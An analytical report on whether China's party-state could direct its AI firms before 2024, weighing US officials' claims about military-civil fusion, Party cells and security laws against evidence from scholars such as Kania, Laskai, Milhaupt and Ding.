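# Could Beijing direct its AI firms at will? China's party-state and its technology firms in AI race analysis before 2024

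## Why did it matter whether Beijing controlled its AI firms?

In July 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan), which set the goal of leading the world in artificial intelligence by 2030. The plan drew a great deal of attention abroad and set off numerous reports that China had already overtaken the United States. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay from the Washington think tank New America, called those reports unfounded. In this report, "race analysis" means writing that treats AI development as a contest between rivals and considers how each will act. Such analysis has to identify the rivals, and before 2024 much of it treated "China" as a single player whose government could command its technology firms.

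China's AI firms were mostly private. They earned their money from search, shopping, games and cameras, and the largest had begun investing in AI well before the government set any targets. They also operated under a ruling party that faces few legal limits. Much of the reasoning about an AI race depended on whether the party could make these firms do what it wanted, which is a question about Chinese politics and company law.

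### The party-state

China is a party-state, meaning that the Communist Party directs the government, the courts and the army. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes parallel Party and government hierarchies that run from Beijing down to small towns. At every level the Party's leader outranks the government's, so a city's Party secretary is above its mayor. Xi Jinping has led the Party since 2012 and has been president since 2013, but his power comes from the Party post. A Party commission also oversees the supreme court, the prosecutors and the police and security ministries, so a company contesting an order from the leadership cannot count on an independent judge.

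Four bodies recur in any account of Chinese AI:

- The State Council is the cabinet, which runs the government's ministries and issued the 2017 AI plan.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology is a fairly small ministry that controlled most of the central government's research money and led the office set up to carry out the plan.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, data and cybersecurity.
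- The People's Liberation Army is the military, which formally serves the Party and not the country.

The Cyberspace Administration is one institution with two nameplates, one for the state and one for the Party, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Since 2018 it has belonged to the Party's Central Committee, outside the State Council's system, and it does not publish its budget or internal structure as ordinary agencies do. The army had three organisations in the office that carried out the AI plan. According to New America, it was mainly interested in getting private advances into military use quickly, which was also an aim of military-civil fusion, the national strategy for joining the civilian and defence economies.

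### State-owned firms and private ones

On paper, a state-owned firm has a public body as its controlling shareholder, while a private firm belongs to its founders and investors, who choose the managers and expect a profit. For the biggest state-owned industrial groups, the public body is a commission under the State Council. *The State as Owner* (Milhaupt, 2020) counted it as the sole shareholder of 96 parent companies, some with hundreds of subsidiaries. The Party influences the choice, pay and removal of senior managers at state-owned firms, who typically hold a Party rank equivalent to their corporate one.

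*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that in practice the Chinese state has less control over state-owned firms, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. *Why Mixed-Ownership Reforms Cannot Fix China's State Sector* (2016), by the same two legal scholars, gives examples of both. In March 2010 the state's shareholding commission ordered 78 state-owned firms to leave the property market, in an effort to cool house prices. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had obeyed, and many had invested more in property. But also in 2010, the state planning agency called in the main cooking-oil producers and told them to freeze their prices for four months, and they did. In 2009 a state-owned steelmaker took 67 per cent of a private rival under a provincial restructuring plan, although the rival's owner had fought hard against the deal.

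Political ties are common too. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of China's 100 largest private firms, and of eight of its ten largest internet firms, sat or had sat in bodies such as people's congresses. This is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because those bodies have largely symbolic powers and businesspeople have their own reasons for wanting a seat. Membership brings them closer to banks and regulators, and may help keep competitors out. Milhaupt and Zheng see influence running in both directions, since officials need growth and reward firms that can deliver it with loans, subsidies and protection.

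Chinese company law also provides for Party cells inside private companies. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) reported that the central government was exploring Party committees and "special management shares", small state stakes with special rights attached, as ways to gain more influence over the large technology firms. This suggests that the government did not think its existing influence was enough.

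### The firms that led Chinese AI

Three of the leading firms are often grouped as the BATs. According to Shen's *China's Tech Giants*, Baidu started in search, Alibaba in e-commerce and Tencent in social media and mobile games. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, whose recommendation algorithms select what hundreds of millions of people watch. SenseTime sells facial recognition. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists it in a 2025 history of Chinese AI policy as one of three Chinese companies that dominated the world market in the early 2020s.

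Huawei and iFlytek are harder to classify as private. Huawei makes telecoms equipment and its own AI chips. On paper, its employees hold the shares through a special scheme and the state holds none, but it has received major funding from state banks. iFlytek specialises in voice recognition. Its largest shareholder in 2023 was the state-owned carrier China Mobile, with 10.7 per cent, according to the financial news service Yicai Global.

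The same firms also helped build China's large AI models. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 such models released between 2020 and 2022. Alibaba helped build seven of them and Baidu four. Huawei helped build one with 207 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit laboratory sponsored by the science ministry and the city's Party committee and government, appears most often, with nine. The state therefore helped build models as well as regulate them, usually in partnership with universities and sometimes with the firms. China approved its first eight chatbots for public release in August 2023, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*,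 from the Berlin research institute MERICS.

### One player or many

If Beijing commanded its AI firms, China would be a single player in the race, which would make it both a more alarming rival and a more useful partner to an agreement. The government could pool the engineers, data and chips of companies that would otherwise compete, and it could seize a system built by a private laboratory and give it to the army. It could also promise another government that its firms would stop some dangerous line of work, and keep that promise.

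If Beijing does not control its AI firms, the race has many players, each with customers and investors to satisfy. Baidu competes with Alibaba at least as much as with Google. Firms duplicate each other's work, guard their data, and build what sells, which may have no military use. A promise from Beijing to slow down is only as reliable as its ability to police the firms.

Ding took the second view as early as March 2018. He listed the idea that China's AI strategy was top-down and "monolithic" among the myths about it. In his account, the central government provided guidance, but ministries, companies, university laboratories and local governments each pursued their own interests. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a US$5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan appeared.

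Misjudging Beijing's control in either direction is harmful. Analysts who overrate it may urge Washington to race against a mobilisation that is not taking place, or to sign an agreement that Beijing cannot make its firms follow. Analysts who underrate it may assume that the army cannot get access to a model in a private company's data centre.

### Three powers

Both suppositions are too blunt, because "control" covers several abilities and a government can have one without the others. Three are worth keeping apart:

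- The power to stop is the state's ability to block, fine or close down what a firm is doing.
- The power to take is its ability to obtain a firm's data, technology or help on demand.
- The power to direct is its ability to make firms build what it wants, to the standard it wants.

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou called Lanting has a popular chatbot and a model it trained itself, and an official orders it to close the chatbot. The official needs to know almost nothing about AI. App stores can remove the product, carriers can cut the connection, and anyone with a phone can check by that evening whether the chatbot still works. Lanting would be foolish to refuse, because its offices, licences and founder are all within the state's reach.

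Next the official asks for the model itself, which is only a little harder to get, because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied. Lanting might hand over last year's version, or leave out the code and know-how that make the model useful, and the official would need expert help to notice. But Lanting already has the model, so the official can probably get most of it with a credible threat.

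Then the official orders Lanting to build a better model than anyone else's by the end of next year. Nobody at Lanting knows how to do that, and the official cannot write down the steps. If the result is second-rate, the official cannot tell whether the engineers were idle, backed the wrong method, lacked chips or simply met a hard problem, and so does not know whether to punish them, pay them more or wait. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which the person giving an order cannot fully see or judge the work of the person carrying it out. Lanting may also need things from outside China, such as advanced chips, and its best researchers may leave. The state can supply money, data and computing power, which improve the odds of success but do not guarantee it.

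Closing a product requires a firm to stop doing something, and handing over a model requires it to give up something it already has. Building a better model than anyone else's requires invention, and threats are a poor way to get it. They may even do harm, since investors who expect the state to take whatever Lanting builds have less reason to fund it. Some orders fall between these extremes. Officials may well be able to push a company out of games and into chips, for instance, but this doesn't ensure that its chips will be good.

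China's own record has a rough parallel. Milhaupt and Zheng recount that Huawei, then a young private company, developed a telephone switch with more capacity than any other on the Chinese market, and received government support only afterwards. Huawei overtook Julong, a competitor formed from eight state-owned firms under the supervision of ministries and the military, which suggests that state command was not enough to produce the best switch. This is one case, from an older and simpler technology, and Huawei later had plenty of state help.

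The Cyberspace Administration's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms show the same divide on a smaller scale. Platforms added a switch that let users turn recommendations off, which any inspector can check. But the rules also required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which the Carnegie Endowment judged too vague to enforce.

Firms do not automatically obey orders to stop, either. Beijing ordered 78 state-owned firms to leave the property market, and almost three years later most still had not complied. Compliance is much easier to check for one famous app than for the investments of dozens of sprawling groups. A ban on a public AI chatbot would therefore be far easier to enforce than a ban on a kind of AI research that companies can carry on out of sight.

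Evidence that the state had one power over its firms is therefore poor evidence that it had another. A record fine on an internet company is good evidence that the state could stop a firm from doing something, but almost no evidence that it could have made that company build a better model.

### Timeline, 2013–2023

In the crackdown on Chinese internet firms, Beijing imposed fines, blocked listings and wrote new rules. The chronologies in Kwan's *Tightening Regulation of Private Enterprises in China* and Zhang's *A timeline of China’s 32-month Big Tech crackdown* both begin with the halted share sale of the payments company Ant Group.

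| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Xi Jinping becomes president | Congressional Research Service |
| November 2013 | Party leaders adopt plans to mix state and private ownership in state-owned firms | Milhaupt and Zheng |
| August 2014 | State Council gives the reorganised Cyberspace Administration authority over online content | DigiChina |
| March 2016 | Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | Ding |
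| July 2017 | State Council issues the 2017 AI plan | Ding |
| November 2017 | Science ministry names Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek as the first AI "national team" | New America |
| March 2018 | Party reorganisation lists the Cyberspace Administration under the Central Committee | DigiChina |
| November 2020 | Authorities halt Ant Group's share sale | Kwan |
| April 2021 | Regulators fine Alibaba about US$2.8 billion | Kwan |
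| July 2021 | Cyberspace Administration opens a review of the ride-hailing firm Didi, two days after its New York listing | DigiChina |
| March 2022 | Rules on recommendation algorithms begin | Carnegie Endowment |
| July 2022 | Cyberspace Administration fines Didi US$1.2 billion | DigiChina |
| October 2022 | United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China | Carnegie Endowment |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Carnegie Endowment |
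| July 2023 | China issues its rules on generative AI | Carnegie Endowment |
| July 2023 | Authorities fine Ant Group nearly US$1 billion | Zhang |
| August 2023 | Baidu and others release the first approved chatbots to the public | MERICS |

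## Who said Beijing could command its technology firms, and on what grounds?

Between 2018 and 2020, senior American officials repeatedly told companies and allied governments that a Chinese technology firm could not refuse the Communist Party. Most of them wanted allies to stop buying Huawei's network equipment, or wanted Google to explain why it had opened an AI laboratory in Beijing, and an AI race was a less immediate concern. The claim spread beyond these disputes, and by January 2021 military-civil fusion had become "a key analytic driver" of the technological competition between the United States and China, according to CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

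### Ford's argument

Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, gave the fullest official version of this claim. His bureau had proposed Huawei for the Entity List, a Commerce Department register that restricts American business with the organisations on it, and Commerce added Huawei and its affiliates, 69 entities in all, in May 2019. That September, in *Huawei and its Siblings, the Chinese Tech Giants*, Ford (2019) defended the decision to a conference of friendly governments and explained the reasons for it.

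Ford argued first that firms like Huawei, even if private on paper, were "in key ways not genuinely private companies", because the Party had several holds on them. One was the Party cell, a unit of Party members inside a company. Cells had existed for years, but under Xi Jinping they were spreading, even into foreign-owned firms. Ford said little about what a cell can do. He also pointed to the pressures and rewards officials could use, and to a security apparatus "in no way shy" about coercion.

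Ford also cited the National Intelligence Law, which he said requires every organisation in China to cooperate with the intelligence services. He said the laws on national security, counter-terrorism and cybersecurity contain similar provisions. Huawei's executives had said publicly that Chinese law gave the government no authority to make them install back doors, or hidden ways into a system, but Ford said this was untrue. He added that a company that objected could not turn to independent courts, because the Party runs them. By contrast, if Washington asked Google or Facebook for all their user information, it would almost certainly face lawsuits.

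Ford concluded that Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and ZTE (another telecoms manufacturer) had "no meaningful ability to tell the Chinese Communist Party 'no'".

Ford's point about the courts is the strongest part of his argument. A firm can live with a vague duty to cooperate if an independent judge can narrow it. The exact wording matters much less when the firm can appeal only to the people who made the demand, so his argument would hold even if the statutes were narrower than he claimed. The party cells add little to the argument, because he never explained how they would get a firm to comply with a request.

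The requests Ford had in mind were for access to foreign technology and networks, information about foreign business partners and patterns of trade, and the profiles, activity and locations of foreign users. Firms already have these things or can get them, so his claim is about Beijing's power to take them.

He qualified this by saying that such help "may not necessarily occur routinely", though it could, and presumably would, whenever the Party found it useful. The claim is therefore hard to refute, since years without a single demand would be consistent with it. A government deciding whether Huawei should build its telephone network may reasonably care only that a demand is possible, but anyone forecasting an AI race needs to know how often demands come and what they produce.

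Ford had dropped this caution by April 2020, when he told American businesses of the "now-routine diversion" of advanced technology from civilian organisations to the army and security services. The talk was published as New Paradigms Forum's *Preventing U.S. Industry’s Exploitation by China’s “Military-Civil Fusion” Strategy*. It would have left a listener with a much stronger impression than his earlier statement, though the two do not strictly conflict, because the earlier one concerned requests to the big technology firms and the later one a flow from civilian organisations in general.

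### A duty to share with the army

Other officials described a broader obligation than Ford's 2019 version, in which a firm must help when asked. In *US-China Affairs*, a speech he gave as vice-president in October 2019, Pence (2019) said that "by law and presidential fiat" every company in China, including foreign ones, had to pass its technology on to the army. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo told Silicon Valley executives in January 2020 that Chinese companies and researchers had to do so "under penalty of law", as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Make sure US technology doesn't power Orwellian surveillance state*. Neither man named the law when making the claim.

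Two months later a senior official gave reporters a background briefing, recorded in the State Department's *The PRC’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2020). The official first said, much as Pompeo had, that Chinese partners in joint ventures had a standing duty to share useful technology with the army. A reporter then asked what evidence there was that Huawei was a branch of the military. The official knew of no commander or platoon inside Huawei, and instead cited two security laws that would compel the company to hand over data "if the Chinese Government seeks that cooperation". The duty the official now described applied only when the government made a request.

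A standing duty, if firms obeyed it, would deliver every useful model to the army without anyone asking, but a duty to answer requests leaves the army to find out what exists and judge whether it has received the real thing. The official who wanted Lanting's model faced that problem. Anna Puglisi, a China specialist who had worked in US counterintelligence, described the narrower duty as it applied to individuals. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, she wrote that Chinese scientists and businesspeople have to respond if the government or security services ask for information, whatever their personal views.

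A year earlier, Pence (2018) had made a different sort of claim in *On the Administration's Policy toward China*. He said that American joint ventures in China had to set up Party organisations, which gave the Party a voice "and perhaps a veto" in hiring and investment. A veto would let the Party block decisions by these ventures, but he also said that Beijing had "directed its bureaucrats and businesses" to obtain American intellectual property by any means necessary.

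### Google's laboratory in Beijing

In 2017 Google decided to open a laboratory in Beijing. In June 2018, after protests by its staff, it said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with AI. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, linked the two decisions that month. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US* (2018) reported his argument that Google was helping the Chinese army "indirectly and inadvertently".

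In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American military officer, discussed Google's benefit to the Chinese military in the Senate. In the transcript published by Senator Hawley's office, *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing “Direct* (2019), Dunford agreed that the benefit was indirect, then called it "more of a direct benefit" a few sentences later without offering any new fact.

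A week later Dunford gave his reasoning, which Defense One's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford, Who Will Meet* (2019) quotes at length. He said that a company doing business in China will have to accept a Party cell, and that the cell will lead to the company's intellectual property reaching the army. He also called separating the Party, the government and the army "a distinction without a difference". Dunford was right that the army answers to the Party, but organisations that answer to the same Party do not automatically share what they have. The weakest part of his argument is the claim about the cell, because he did not say how Party members on the staff would get hold of a company's secrets, or give a case in which they had.

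Acting Defence Secretary Patrick Shanahan told the same Senate hearing that the state's control of state-owned companies and its influence over private ones gave the military a "direct pipeline" to civilian technology. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*, Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military innovation at CNAS, said she knew of no definitive evidence in open sources that Google's work in China had directly benefited Chinese military technology. But she thought the risk was real, and noted that two of Google's current or potential partners, Fudan and Tsinghua universities, were committed to military-civil fusion.

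The argument intensified that summer, when the investor Peter Thiel accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" choice to work with the Chinese military. Ash Carter, a defence secretary under Barack Obama, responded on television. The Washington Times (2019) reported that he avoided the word "treasonous" but said that in China "you don't know whether you're working on a project for the military". Carter's statement is about what an outsider can find out, and it would be true whether the army took everything or secretly took only a little.

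Thiel (2019), in *Good for Google, Bad for America*, a New York Times article of 1 August, quoted Carter's remark and added, "No intensive investigation is required to confirm this." As proof, he cited the Communist Party's constitution, to which Xi had added the principle of "civil-military fusion" in 2017. According to Thiel, that principle requires all research done in China to be shared with the army. Thiel was therefore certain that every project was military, whereas Carter had been unsure which ones were.

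Thiel had an interest in the matter. As a New York Times column, *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley* (2019), pointed out, he sat on the board of Facebook, a rival of Google's, and chaired Palantir, a data company with large government contracts. His article also did not mention what the administration he supported had said about the accusation. Eight days before the article appeared, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and President Trump had looked into it and knew of nothing in Google's dealings with the Chinese government that raised concerns. Hendel (2019), in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*, adds that Mnuchin described Google's work in China as "very minimal" and open-source. Mnuchin's statement was far from a thorough clearance, since he and Trump had just met Google's chief executive and come away reassured.

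### Kania, Schmidt's commission and Lee

Kania wrote of "Beijing's power to command the tech sector" in *China's AI Giants Can't Say No to the Party* (2018), an article in Foreign Policy. She reported that most of the major technology companies had Party secretaries, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Baidu had also set up a joint laboratory with a state-owned defence group to improve military command systems. She quoted unusually frank remarks that the chief executive of Sogou, a search company, had made that spring and that censors later removed. He said a firm might be asked to form a Party committee or to let the state buy a stake. Firms that agreed could get "massive support", he said, while those that preferred their own way would find life "more painful than in the past".

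This is better evidence than Dunford's, because it comes from someone subject to the pressure and describes how it works. It also describes a choice, though one where choosing wrong could have serious consequences. Kania did not infer that the pressure would produce good technology. She wrote that the Chinese system had "critical weaknesses", and in 2019 she told IEEE Spectrum that reasserting Party control might hinder innovation and prove self-defeating.

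Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, an independent body that Congress set up and that delivered its final report in March 2021. The commission mainly criticized the United States, warning in its *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that the country was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It wanted Washington to take a larger part in technology, but said in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* that it did not want five-year plans, a state-run economy or "China-style 'military-civil fusion'", implying that China had all three.

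But little in the commission's programme depended on that picture. Schmidt asked for federal spending on AI research to reach US$32 billion a year by 2026, according to Klein's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China, national security commission report* in the South China Morning Post. The commission's report also called for a lead of two generations over China in semiconductors, according to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). Both proposals would make equal sense if China had many talented firms that ignored their government.

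Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's business in China and now headed a fund that invested in Chinese start-ups, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. He argued that the main breakthroughs in AI had already happened and that the advantage was passing to whoever applied them best. He thought this favoured China, which had enormous amounts of data from people who did so much on their phones, plenty of competent engineers, and entrepreneurs hardened by years of copying and undercutting one another. In his account, the government helped by signalling its priorities, and local officials then rushed to offer subsidies, office space and investment, much of which would go to waste.

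Lee's book presents China as a formidable competitor, but it gives little support to the idea that Beijing directed its firms. The entrepreneurs Lee describes work hard because a rival will otherwise destroy them. He thought this pressure made them good entrepreneurs, and a state that pooled their efforts would remove it.

### From taking to directing

| Speaker | Claim | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Pence, October 2018 | Party organisations in joint ventures may have a veto | Stop |
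| Pence, October 2018 | Beijing directed businesses to obtain American technology | Direct |
| Dunford, March 2019, in Defense One | Party cells lead to the army getting firms' intellectual property | Take |
| Shanahan, March 2019, in IEEE Spectrum | The army has a "direct pipeline" to civilian technology | Take |
| Carter, July 2019, in The Washington Times | Outsiders cannot tell which projects are military | None asserted |
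| Thiel, August 2019 | All research done in China goes to the army | Take |
| Ford, September 2019 | Firms cannot refuse requests for access and data | Take |
| Ford, September 2019 | Firms act like state-owned ones when the Party wants something done | Direct |
| Pence, October 2019; Pompeo, January 2020 | Firms must share technology with the army | Take |
| Kania, August 2018 | Beijing can command the sector, perhaps to its own cost | Direct, with doubts about results |
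| NSCAI, March 2021 | China has a state-directed economy (implied) | Direct |
| Lee, 2018 | Government encourages and subsidises competing firms | None beyond encouragement |

Ford appears twice because he made two claims in his speech but argued for only one. The laws and the courts explain why a firm would hand over data. But Ford also said that whenever the Party really wanted such firms to do something, they would almost certainly act as "the functional equivalent of state-owned enterprises", and he called them instruments of China's geopolitical strategy. That claim covers much more than handing over data. Comparing the firms to state-owned enterprises doesn't even show that they would obey, since many of the 78 state-owned firms that Beijing ordered out of the property market stayed in it.

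Ford did give examples of firms actively helping the state. An article on a government military-civil fusion website in December 2018 reported that products and technologies from Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Lenovo had gone into the research, production and repair of weapons. Police in one district had used Huawei's mobile terminals to inspect more than 450,000 people. Huawei had partnerships with the army, the Ministry of State Security and military research institutes, and Ford said it had lied about them. These examples are good evidence that the firms worked with the security services, but they don't show whether the firms did so on orders or for money. The army's use of Lenovo's computers, for instance, doesn't show that it directed the company.

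In his 2018 speech, Pence said that the Party aimed to control 90 per cent of the world's most advanced industries, including AI, and in the next sentence that Beijing directed its businesses to obtain American technology. If anything, an order to acquire existing technology counts against the idea that Beijing could command invention. Ford conceded the same point when he said that Chinese firms had a mandate to go abroad for technologies "they cannot themselves produce".

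The State Department's 2020 web page *What is Military-Civil Fusion (MCF)?* has the boldest wording. It says the Party was reorganising Chinese science "to ensure that new innovations simultaneously advance economic and military development". A government can reorganise research but cannot ensure what it yields, and the page gives no reason to think China is an exception. It also says the strategy "allows" more civilian enterprises to do classified military work, which sounds more like opening a closed market to new suppliers than like conscription.

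### What the claim was for

In *Technology and Power in China's Geopolitical Ambitions*, his testimony to a congressional commission three months before his Huawei speech, Ford (2019) called for tighter controls on technology leaving the United States, including stricter export rules, closer screening of foreign investments and visa applicants, and better defences against hacking. He rejected anything like a complete technology boycott and warned against treating every Chinese student as a threat. Pompeo likewise told his Silicon Valley audience that he was not asking them to leave China. In his speeches, Pence defended tariffs on US$250 billion of Chinese goods and urged allies to keep Beijing out of their 5G mobile networks.

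Others went further, with CNAS recording calls for Microsoft and Google to stop working with Chinese counterparts and for "decoupling", the separation of the two countries' supply chains and research. Schmidt's commission opposed a complete break. Klein reported that the commission thought the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or all trade in technology.

Most of these measures can be justified by Beijing's power to take what its firms hold. If officials can extract whatever a Chinese firm has, selling that firm sensitive technology is risky, whether or not they can also make it invent more. Ford's argument was therefore a reasonable basis for export controls, but a poor one for predicting that Beijing would mobilise its firms to win an AI race. That prediction depends on the power to make firms invent more, which Ford asserted without arguing for it.

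American companies used the Chinese threat to argue against restrictions on their own industry. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, collects examples. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies like facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing of powerful AI models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

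These arguments depend on Chinese firms being strong and lightly regulated, which is nearly the opposite of what Ford described. Both could be true, since a government may watch its firms closely over politics and leave them alone over safety. But by 2024 China was already approving chatbots before their public release, so it was an odd example of a country that regulated its companies lightly.

A threat may be real even if some people find it convenient. Transformer grants that some who invoke China have "legitimate concerns", and the officials who made the argument often hurt American business, by restricting sales to Huawei and embarrassing Google. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips at issue, has attacked export controls as misguided. Transformer also has ties to the debate. It discloses that its main funder, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded research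 groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's controls on chips for China.

A speaker's motives can be a reason to ask for evidence, and sometimes that evidence is missing. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build AI as capable as people, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

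## Did military-civil fusion oblige AI firms to serve the army?

In *Myths and Realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (CNAS, 2021), Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai reported that they could find no Chinese law requiring AI firms to hand their technology to the army. They had looked for one after Thiel, Pence and Pompeo each told Americans that such a duty existed. They also accepted that the party-state could obtain a company's technology without any law.

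Kania and Laskai organised the study around four beliefs that they thought wrong or too simple: that Xi Jinping had invented military-civil fusion, that it gave China a clear and perhaps decisive military advantage, that companies had a legal duty to take part, and that nearly all already did. The last two bear most directly on whether the army could count on private AI laboratories.

### A policy older than Xi

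*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces Chinese leaders' efforts to integrate the civilian and defence economies to 1978. Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, which would help the economy and make them more efficient. Further reforms followed in the 1980s and 1990s. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007, and in 2012 he was still urging the Party to find a "Chinese-style path" to integrating the two sectors, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*.

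By then, China's most inventive companies were private and sold to consumers, while the army still bought its weapons mainly from state-owned groups. These groups had a state-protected monopoly and little reason to let newcomers in. Kania and Laskai add that corruption and familiarity seem to have kept some senior officers buying from them even when a private company may have had something better. Xi therefore wanted technology to flow from civilian firms to the army, whereas Deng had mostly wanted arms makers to help the civilian economy.

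Xi made fusion a national strategy and set up a central commission to oversee it. Kania and Laskai take this as a sign of weakness, arguing that leaders would not have given the policy so much attention if earlier reforms had worked. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since governments also promote policies that are going well. Better evidence is that Xi largely abandoned reform of the big state-owned groups that were keeping private firms out, though he did confront corruption in the army. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement*, a 2021 article in Asia Policy, suggests that fusion may be one more example of how hard China finds it to bring market forces into its state-owned sector.

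### Money, licences and tenders

The policy relies mostly on making defence work easier and more profitable. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 investment funds, set up since 2015, that specialise in companies connected with fusion. Many are government guidance funds, which public bodies create to steer money into industries the state favours. Together, the funds expected to raise over US$68.5 billion.

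That figure made headlines, and it is far larger than the US$44 million 2019 budget of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial technology firms. But the Chinese figure is a target spread over several years. Most Chinese government funds have to raise about two-thirds of their money outside government, and officials often announce the total they want before they have it. Kania and Laskai found signs that some funds never spent everything they raised. They also wondered whether some of the money went back to the state-owned arms makers, which would strengthen the companies that fusion was supposed to expose to competition.

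Licensing requirements, by contrast, keep firms out of military work. Getting the necessary licences could take several years and cost as much as a million yuan, or about US$141,000. A company needs a special certificate to develop or produce advanced weapons, and about 1,000 private companies held one at the beginning of 2016, only some 300 more than in 2010. That count excludes companies whose work for the army does not require the certificate. A report from late 2018 put the number of private companies with a separate permit for making military equipment at 2,300, many of which probably held both.

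The rules on foreign investment were a bigger obstacle for the leading AI firms. A company could not get the licences it needed to participate fully in fusion if it had foreign investors, even from Hong Kong or Macau, or if its Chinese owner had a foreign spouse. Kania and Laskai thought this would exclude many of China's leading technology companies, the firms that a state trying to win an AI race would most want to mobilise. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 gave up its American listing and relisted in China, apparently to prove its loyalty and qualify for sensitive work.

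However, officials could make exceptions to the bar for an especially valuable company, and a firm can help the army in ways that need no weapons licence. Baidu, whose shares trade in New York, still opened its command-systems laboratory with the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group.

The army has also tried to become a better customer. Since 2015 it has been moving more of its purchasing onto public platforms where companies can see tenders and bid. Its science and technology commission set up a "rapid-response small group" in Shenzhen, a centre of the electronics industry, to find commercial products with military uses. It has held prize competitions in the style of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Chinese specialists study the American system closely and also call it "military-civil fusion", and many think the United States has taken fusion further than any other country.

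All this had brought in rather few companies by the end of the decade. Chinese experts estimated that 2 per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work in 2019, mainly in auxiliary roles, compared with less than 1 per cent in 2010. Evidently no one was enforcing a general duty on private firms to serve the army. But the percentages are a poor guide to AI, because a small number of companies led the field. If most of them were among the 2 per cent, the army would have access to much of what it wanted. Kania and Laskai also give no American figure for comparison, and most high-tech firms in any country probably sell nothing to its army.

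### What the laws require

Kania and Laskai point out that the 2017 amendment to the Communist Party's constitution, which Thiel had cited as proof of a duty, only adds fusion to a list of seven strategies for Party members to carry out, alongside aims such as revitalising the countryside. The Party's constitution applies to its members, and the Party revises it every five years to reflect the leadership's priorities. China's national constitution, which the amendment did not change, is a separate document that binds everyone in the country, at least in theory, and is rarely revised. The founder of an AI company may well be a Party member, but the clause does not require that founder to hand anything over.

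A group of security laws better supports the officials' claims. The provisions in the table come from Kania and Laskai and from two articles on the legal website Lawfare. *Data Security and U.S.-China Tech Entanglement* (Sacks 2020) grew out of testimony to the US Senate, and *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner 2017) is by a specialist on Chinese policing.

| Law | Article | Provision | Source |
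|---|---|---|---|
| National Defence Law (1997 version) | 9 | The state rewards contributions to defence and can penalise anyone who refuses "national defense obligations" | CNAS |
| National Security Law (2015) | 11 | Citizens, companies, the armed forces and other bodies all have a duty to safeguard national security | CNAS |
| Cybersecurity Law (in force 2017) | 28 | Network operators must give technical support to the police and state security | Sacks |
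| National Intelligence Law (2017) | 7 and 14 | Organisations and citizens must assist intelligence work, and agencies may demand that they do | Tanner |

The defence and security laws are so general that officials could stretch them to cover almost any request. Kania and Laskai accept this, but argue that neither law creates a system for transferring technology. Neither specifies what a company must share, which office to send it to or by when. The defence law had been in force for more than twenty years when they wrote, and they thought it had done little to make the army and civilian companies work together.

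Ford relied most on the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), the most demanding of the four. Under Article 7, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law", in Tanner's translation. Part of the army can invoke this article, because Article 5 counts military intelligence among the agencies that carry out such work, along with state security and the intelligence branches of the police. Article 17 also lets officers of these agencies requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, but they must return them afterwards and pay for any losses.

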